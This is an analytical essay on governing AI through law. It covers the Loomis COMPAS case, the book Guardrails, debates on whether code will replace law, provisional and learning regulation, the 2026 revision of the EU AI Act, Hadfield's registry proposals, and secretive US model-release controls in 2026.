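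In the best-known challenge to a COMPAS score, Eric Loomis appealed to the Wisconsin Supreme Court after a judge referred to his score at sentencing. He argued that he couldn't test its accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court ruled against him in 2016, holding that judges could consider the score if it did not determine the sentence and if the report containing it carried written warnings about its limits. Loomis could correct wrong information about himself, but he could not examine how the tool weighed that information. Gasser's group welcomed an amendment to the Massachusetts bill that would have made information about a tool's risk factors and validation public and available to the defence.

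### The argument of *Guardrails*

The judge in Loomis's case was free to disregard the score. In *Guardrails* (2024), Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argue for preserving that freedom. They use "guardrail" for any social, legal or technical structure that shapes people's decisions from outside. According to the Berkman Klein Center's page for the book's launch, they think regulators have concentrated first on networks and then on data, and should now turn to "decision governance". They worry that as people learn more about flaws in human thinking, they will be more tempted to let machines decide.

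Their case against doing so rests partly on how machines learn. A system trained on past decisions tends to repeat them, including their prejudices, and has little relevant data for unusual cases. As Fuxreiter (2024) summarises the argument in *Book review*, AI works well only if we are content to keep things as they have been. When circumstances change, people need more options, and a system that filters out unusual ones makes society less able to adapt.

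The other part of the case concerns what happens when a rule turns out to be wrong. Boye, who summarised a talk by Mayer-Schönberger, reports his example of a chip that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit. A driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital can break a speed limit and explain herself later. The police may let her go, or a court may recognise an exception that helps the next driver. The chip prevents her from speeding in the first place, so no court ever hears her reason. (The hospital is an addition to Mayer-Schönberger's example.)

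The book borrows a related distinction from the historian Lorraine Daston between thick rules, which come with examples, exceptions and room for judgement, and thin rules, which leave out the context and are therefore easier to program. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger prefer thick rules. They think good guardrails empower individuals, have roots in society and encourage learning, and they ask the people who design guardrails to restrain themselves.

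In *Guardrails*, a blog post accompanying a review for the journal Science, Bryson (2024) agrees that guardrails "are not walls" and that people can climb over or move them. Bryson thinks it very bad that corporations, and sometimes governments, increasingly encode digital, inflexible limits. Kirkus Reviews, in a review also titled *Guardrails*, is less enthusiastic, describing a conceptual framework that will disappoint readers who want a ready-made model of regulation.

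The objection that the proposal stays abstract is fair. A legislator deciding whether to buy a bail tool would learn from the book that judges must be able to overrule it, but not how to keep them from deferring to it. The power to overrule does very little for a defendant if judges never use it. According to Boye, Mayer-Schönberger also fears that people will stop questioning the machine and merely press the button.

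The preference for social guardrails over technical ones also has a problem, because a legal rule can be less flexible than software. A mandatory minimum sentence leaves a judge almost no room for judgement, while software can include an override and record the reason each time someone uses it. The argument is really for rules that people can challenge and revise, whether in a statute or a program. This reading fits Gasser's earlier call to recode law.

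### Whether code will replace law

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who studies computational law, gives contestability a firmer basis than Gasser does. Her *Introductory Address* (2023) treats it as one of three connected elements of the rule of law: the state's powers must check one another, people must be able to contest legal decisions before an independent court, and that court, not the legislature, must settle what the law means. She argues that the gap between a rule and its execution, which many advocates of automation want to close, protects people because without it those who make or enforce the rules would be judges in their own case.

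She distinguishes computational law, in which a system's output itself has legal effect, from tools that only influence the people who decide. She thinks constitutional democracies will reject computational law, but tools that influence decisions could still remake the law. For example, a program that prioritizes some court cases delays others, and officials who draft a statute in code alongside the text may start to write only what code can handle. She also expects appeals to conflict with efficiency. If they slow an automated system down, automation will probably reduce the opportunities to appeal.

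Her further claim that law is "fundamentally incomputable" is more open to dispute. Her main reason is that law depends on human judgement about which rules apply to a case and what they mean in it. She adds that the meaning of words keeps changing, while code keeps the meaning it had when it was written. These objections are strong against turning statutes into if-then rules but weaker against language models, which can interpret a vague term in light of new facts and argue either side. Her institutional argument is stronger, because if an agency controlled the model that reviewed its decisions, the model would not be independent, even if it reasoned better than most judges. Some rules, such as age limits, may also lose little through automation, and Hildebrandt asks whether automating them could even make the law more certain and easier to contest.

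Other theorists expect code to displace much of law. Roger Brownsword gives the example of a golf cart that GPS keeps on its designated path, so the driver has no rule to obey or break. William Lucy points out that modern law mostly judges people by general standards that apply equally to all, with a limited range of excuses. He thinks technological control lacks these features and writes of the "death of law".

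In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, a Cambridge Law Journal article, Ződi and Bódig (2025) agree that the law is changing in important ways but think this prediction is exaggerated. They expect a shifting balance between ways of controlling behaviour, with a larger role for compliance systems and for the private legal systems of internet platforms. Their view is close to Gasser's picture of law as one force among several, but it doesn't settle the question of AI in the courtroom, because they deliberately leave out systems that predict legal decisions and study only code that makes violations impossible or very difficult.

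### AI in support of the rule of law

Gasser's hope that AI could strengthen the rule of law applies most clearly to access to justice. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter and draft an appeal. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, welcomed AI for this reason at a conference in September 2026, according to beck-aktuell's *Legal Tech Day* (2026). She also said that AI-written submissions from laypeople and lawyers were flooding the courts, including the social courts, which hear benefits disputes, and that some of these submissions were full of invented material.

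At the same event, the German digital ministry's parliamentary state secretary described plans for a "digital twin" of legislation, a version that computers can process. Ernst Bürger, a state secretary in Brandenburg, said that everything in a state under the rule of law is rule-based, and that this was very good news for automation. Hildebrandt rejects this understanding of the rule of law. A digital version could still help an official find the right provision, as long as the written text remains authoritative and a citizen can argue that the code misstates it.

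The Oberlandesgericht Bremen's *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), from the presidents of Germany's higher courts, updates a 2022 paper on the uses of AI in the courts and the constitutional and ethical limits on that use. In Austria, Herrmann (2026) found that language models given only a prompt produced plausible legal results but did not consistently follow the order of steps that legal doctrine requires. Herrmann relies partly on research from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. The steps still matter because a losing party needs to see which one to challenge on appeal.

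Little is known about whether any of this helps the public. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* found plenty of work on design and access but little on whether the tools serve the people they are meant for. Hubig plans to handle the courts' extra workload through numerous changes to the procedural codes, and she insists that judges must always have the last word. A judge's final say can protect a benefits claimant only if the judge has enough time to read the file.

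## The limits of law when technology moves fast, and rules built to learn

A rule for AI can fail because legislators wrote it before anyone knew what the rule would have to do. In his GESDA essay, Gasser blames such failures on outdated assumptions about law, especially the idea that it can only control a technology in advance or punish misuse afterwards. He thinks regulators have the authority they need, but their rules are too rigid for a technology that keeps changing.

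### Why conventional regulation falls short

Regulators usually know less about an AI system than the company that built it. Gasser mostly implies this, while Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University argues it directly in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). A government can buy a car and crash-test it, and public science or a published patent explains how most older technologies work. Anyone can question a chatbot, but the company keeps its training methods and the records of millions of conversations private, and a university can't afford to build a comparable model. A regulator who tests a chatbot from outside may not learn that the company has since changed it.

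Even with better information, regulators would still have to decide what the rules are for. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay for The Regulatory Review in February 2026, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger ask what regulators should compare AI with, since human advisers are also biased and make mistakes. A medical chatbot might do worse than a good doctor but better than no doctor, so a rule that demands a doctor's accuracy could protect some patients and leave others without help. The right tools are uncertain too. Gasser warned in his 2024 chapter that a measure can have effects policymakers never considered, such as when a programme to promote AI in public offices adds to environmental damage.

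Legislators who discover a mistake may be reluctant to correct it, because changing a law means renegotiating the bargain behind it. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The original scheme assumed products with a specific purpose, but general-purpose models advanced so quickly in the meantime that lawmakers had to add provisions for them, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues recount in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025).

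The law on the books may also differ from the law in action. Gasser's evidence is Bamberger and Mulligan's research on how much company culture matters to privacy, and Zhang's on the weak enforcement of China's generative AI rules, which Zhang connects to the international AI race and China's economic troubles. Training and better management could help a company with a weak privacy culture, and Gasser wants governments to invest in people who can put rules into practice. But officials who hold back for strategic reasons would still have those reasons if they understood the rules better.

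### From provisional rules to institutions that learn

Gasser's remedy starts with rules that lawmakers treat as provisional. Stefan Kuhlmann, Peter Stegmaier and Kornelia Konrad call this approach tentative governance, and Gasser adopts the term in his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay. Such rules leave room for experiment and should be easy to revise or revoke.

A hypothetical law on AI hiring tools shows how the steps fit together. The legislature requires employers to test their tools for unequal error rates, and the requirement lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The responsible agency records how the tools performed before the law, then collects test results and complaints while it is in force. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want evidence to accumulate like this over the whole life of a rule. If the tests miss most of the discrimination, the legislature replaces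 them. The agency also examines and improves its own methods, which the 2026 essay calls learning "how to learn". For example, it may realise that complaints reveal little, because rejected applicants don't know that a program ranked them, and start auditing a random sample of employers.

Regulatory sandboxes can supply evidence before a product reaches the market. A company brings a product to the regulator, and the two agree on what to test, for how long and with what safeguards. The regulator supervises the test and may relax some obligations while it lasts. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology, and that more than 70 jurisdictions followed.

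The AI Act is the first legislation to require EU member states to set up sandboxes. Under its Article 57, a company that completes a sandbox can obtain a report that helps it show compliance. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but it avoids fines under the Act if it followed the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies still fear penalties under other laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. This fear has some basis, because Article 57 extends the protection to another law only if the authority responsible for that law took part in the supervision. Sandboxes are also limited as a source of evidence because companies volunteer for them, so regulators will learn most about firms willing to be supervised.

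### Learning across borders

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger argue that governments can also learn from one another's rules. The Living Library, a digest of governance research, published an extract from their paper under the title *On the Shoulders of Others*. The paper appears in the reading list of Gasser's GESDA essay as *On the Shoulders of Giants*, published in the Virginia Journal of Law & Technology in 2025.

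Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger accept that countries should harmonise their rules once they know which goals and means are right. If countries do so earlier, they risk lock-in, where they all commit to a rule that is inefficient or pursues the wrong goal. No country would then be trying an alternative that might expose the mistake. The paper draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's contrast between companies that cut costs through scale and companies that invent a new product. Uniform rules bring savings of scale, but innovation is hard to plan and benefits from many different attempts.

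Legal interoperability could keep some of those savings without making the rules identical. Governments might recognise each other's approvals, for example, or adopt common technical standards. Gasser suggests aligning parts of different regimes, such as their tools for assessing risk. Brazil and the EU could agree on what a risk assessment must contain but each decide how much risk to accept. A developer could then write one document for both.

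Gasser's own writing suggests that countries may find it hard to learn from each other's laws. He warns against copying laws from one country into another because values, institutions and existing laws differ. Those differences also make it hard to tell whether a country's rule worked well or its circumstances were simply easier. Comparing countries is therefore likely to reveal more about narrow questions, such as whether audits catch a known defect, than about whether a whole statute works. Having different rules in different countries also does little against harms that cross borders. If one country lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people everywhere can download them.

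The AI Act already binds 27 countries to largely the same rules, so the warning about lock-in applies to it too. This makes the EU's ability to revise the Act even more important.

### Acting once or waiting

The 2026 essay begins with the European Commission's decision, in autumn 2025, to revise the Act before all of it applied. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger are uneasy that both sides were so certain they were right. They recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators could misjudge the main risk in the same way.

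Some people, especially Silicon Valley libertarians, conclude that governments should wait until the problems are clearer. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger compare this to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and point out that a government's inaction also shapes how a technology develops. Acting now may produce ineffective rules with the wrong goals, but the choice is this stark only if governments have a single chance to regulate. They can regulate now and change the rules later. The essay therefore treats revision as a normal and crucial part of regulating anything that keeps changing.

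The case for waiting is stronger than the comparison with pollution suggests. Like Dickinson, the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends relying on existing laws. It adds that waiting has an "option value", because a government can gather evidence before it imposes costs that nobody can recover.

A calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is an even chance that a type of AI product is dangerous. If it is, a rule that costs companies €100 million would prevent €300 million of harm, of which €60 million would occur before the evidence arrives. If the product is safe, the rule prevents nothing. A government that waits, and regulates only if the product proves dangerous, can expect a net benefit of

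½ × (300 − 60 − 100) = €70 million.

Now suppose it adopts the rule at once and repeals it if the product proves safe, by which time companies have spent €40 million that they can't recover. The expected net benefit is

½ × (300 − 100) − ½ × 40 = €80 million.

At even odds, the provisional rule does better than waiting whenever the unrecoverable spending is smaller than the harm that would occur in the meantime. But this assumes that the government repeals the rule if it proves unnecessary. If it never does, the expected benefit falls to €50 million and waiting would have been better. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger concede that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change, so their answer to the advocates of waiting depends on changing how legislatures and agencies work.

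### The revision of the AI Act

The EU completed its revision within a year. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

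In December 2026 the revised Act is therefore law, but its main obligations for high-risk AI don't yet apply. The Council of the EU's adoption announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028. A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, takes effect this month. A companion proposal on data is less advanced. The member states agreed their position only on 21 October, as netzpolitik.org reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and still have to settle the final text with Parliament.

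Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now had warned against changing the Act under pressure from the Trump administration. They feared losing protections they had worked hard to win, and calling the changes "learning" could easily make that loss sound respectable. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger acknowledge that politics shapes regulation, but then set the politics aside to defend revision in general. They don't answer the campaigners' main concern, which is whether this revision followed evidence or pressure.

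The evidence that the EU's revision reflects learning is mixed. The EU postponed the high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone, so it cannot have learned from their effects. It could have learned from the preparations, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The new ban looks more like learning, because it followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok and made the law stricter. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the revision from the opposite side, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and saying that Brussels mainly gained time. A legislature could make such disputes easier to settle by stating beforehand what evidence would justify loosening or tightening a rule.

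Companies have a different objection, because they need stable rules. A business that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than a competitor that waited in the hope of a delay, and companies that expect more delays have reason to wait next time. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite several studies in which uncertainty about the Act made companies hesitate to invest. In the GESDA essay, Gasser proposes combining legal certainty with flexible procedures, but he doesn't explain how. Regular review dates would help, since a company can plan for a rule that may change in a known year. The Council says the revision provides greater legal certainty, although the fixed dates it sets replace earlier fixed dates.

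### Harm that nobody can undo

A government cannot make good use of what it learns from a disaster that leaves nothing to repair. The GESDA essay accepts this in principle and calls for guardrails that allow experiments while preventing irreversible harm. It doesn't explain how to recognise such harm in advance or how much evidence a regulator needs before stepping in.

The 2026 essay uses steam boilers to show that regulators can fear the wrong thing, but their history also shows how much harm can occur while lawmakers learn from experience. In the 1830s, the American government paid for experiments on why boilers exploded. Congress passed a weak inspection law for steamboats in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852, after many more fatal explosions. Each explosion was limited to one boat, whereas a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might cause far greater harm the first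 time. For risks like that, lawmakers have to impose some restrictions before the evidence is complete, such as a requirement to test a model before release. They can still revise those restrictions if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared.

### Whether the AI Act's institutions can learn

Lewis and colleagues argue that the AI Act should serve at first as a framework for learning which technical and legal measures work. They also show that this will be hard, partly because lessons have to pass between many authorities. When they wrote, ten Irish agencies and departments were monitoring products under existing EU laws that the Act builds on, and nine other bodies were protecting fundamental rights. Large multinational companies supply most of the experts who write technical standards, because small firms and civil society groups struggle to pay for long-term participation. The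 standards may therefore reflect what those companies have learned and omit what people affected by their systems know.

A Harvard professor raised a similar concern about Gasser's 2024 essay in one of the replies published as *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. The professor welcomed his call to train more people but asked who is "at the table" when others decide what AI is for and how much risk is acceptable. The professor proposed experimenting with ways to include workers' groups, faith organisations and others in both governance and design.

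Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use a diagram known as Coleman's bathtub to examine how evidence could get from companies to lawmakers. In the diagram, pressure runs down from the law to individual companies, and evidence runs back up. Companies test their systems, national and EU authorities collect the results, and the Commission uses them to adapt the rules. A single company's result is rarely enough to justify a change, so the authorities have to combine many results.

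The study finds that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for doing this. For example, if one sandbox reports a tool's false positive rate and another reports only how often its high-risk labels prove correct, the Commission can't combine the two. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues propose shared technical test environments that would measure properties such as accuracy and bias reproducibly. They also note that cooperation between regulators and industry has produced few success stories. Both studies examine the design of the Act's institutions, not their results. Results from a complete network of sandboxes will take longer still, because the revision postponed the setup deadline to August 2027.

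### Hadfield's alternative

Hadfield sees much the same uncertainty, but she would first build the institutions that produce rules. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work, and the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield would also register AI agents, which carry out tasks such as signing contracts with little supervision, so that anyone harmed by an agent can find a person or company to sue.

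Hadfield's most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market for regulation. The government would set an outcome, for instance that self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers. Several licensed private regulators would compete to work out the technical requirements, and every AI company in that field would have to hire one of them. Hadfield expects this to attract investment in testing methods that governments can't develop alone.

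AI companies would prefer a lenient private regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose its licence, and therefore all its customers, if its methods failed to achieve the required outcome. That could work for car accidents, which officials can count. It would work less well for biological weapons, because years without an attack would not show whether the regulator had been careful or lucky. The registry is the more convincing proposal, since it requires little of companies and would give regulators information they now lack. It would also complement Gasser's approach, because an agency can't revise its rules sensibly without knowing what companies are building.

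### Flexible rules that nobody can read

The American government handled advanced models flexibly in 2026, but with little of the openness that Gasser's approach needs. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models before their release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security the administration could not lawfully have introduced without authority from Congress.

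Officials soon intervened anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026). Later in June, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default".

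The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about it, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In October, Conner still found it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share their models with other governments.

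The arrangement did let officials restrict a model and restore it within three weeks, which could be valuable if a new model turned out to be dangerous. But a company can't show that it has met criteria it hasn't seen, and a court has little to check a decision against. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are learning from one case to the next. In his GESDA essay, Gasser asks institutions to share what they learn and to stay within legitimate limits, but secret rules make it very hard to verify that they do either.

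Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Hadfield's registry would also keep companies' disclosures confidential, but the legal rules on who must register and what they must disclose would be public. The American government could likewise publish its criteria and an appeals procedure while keeping the test results secret.
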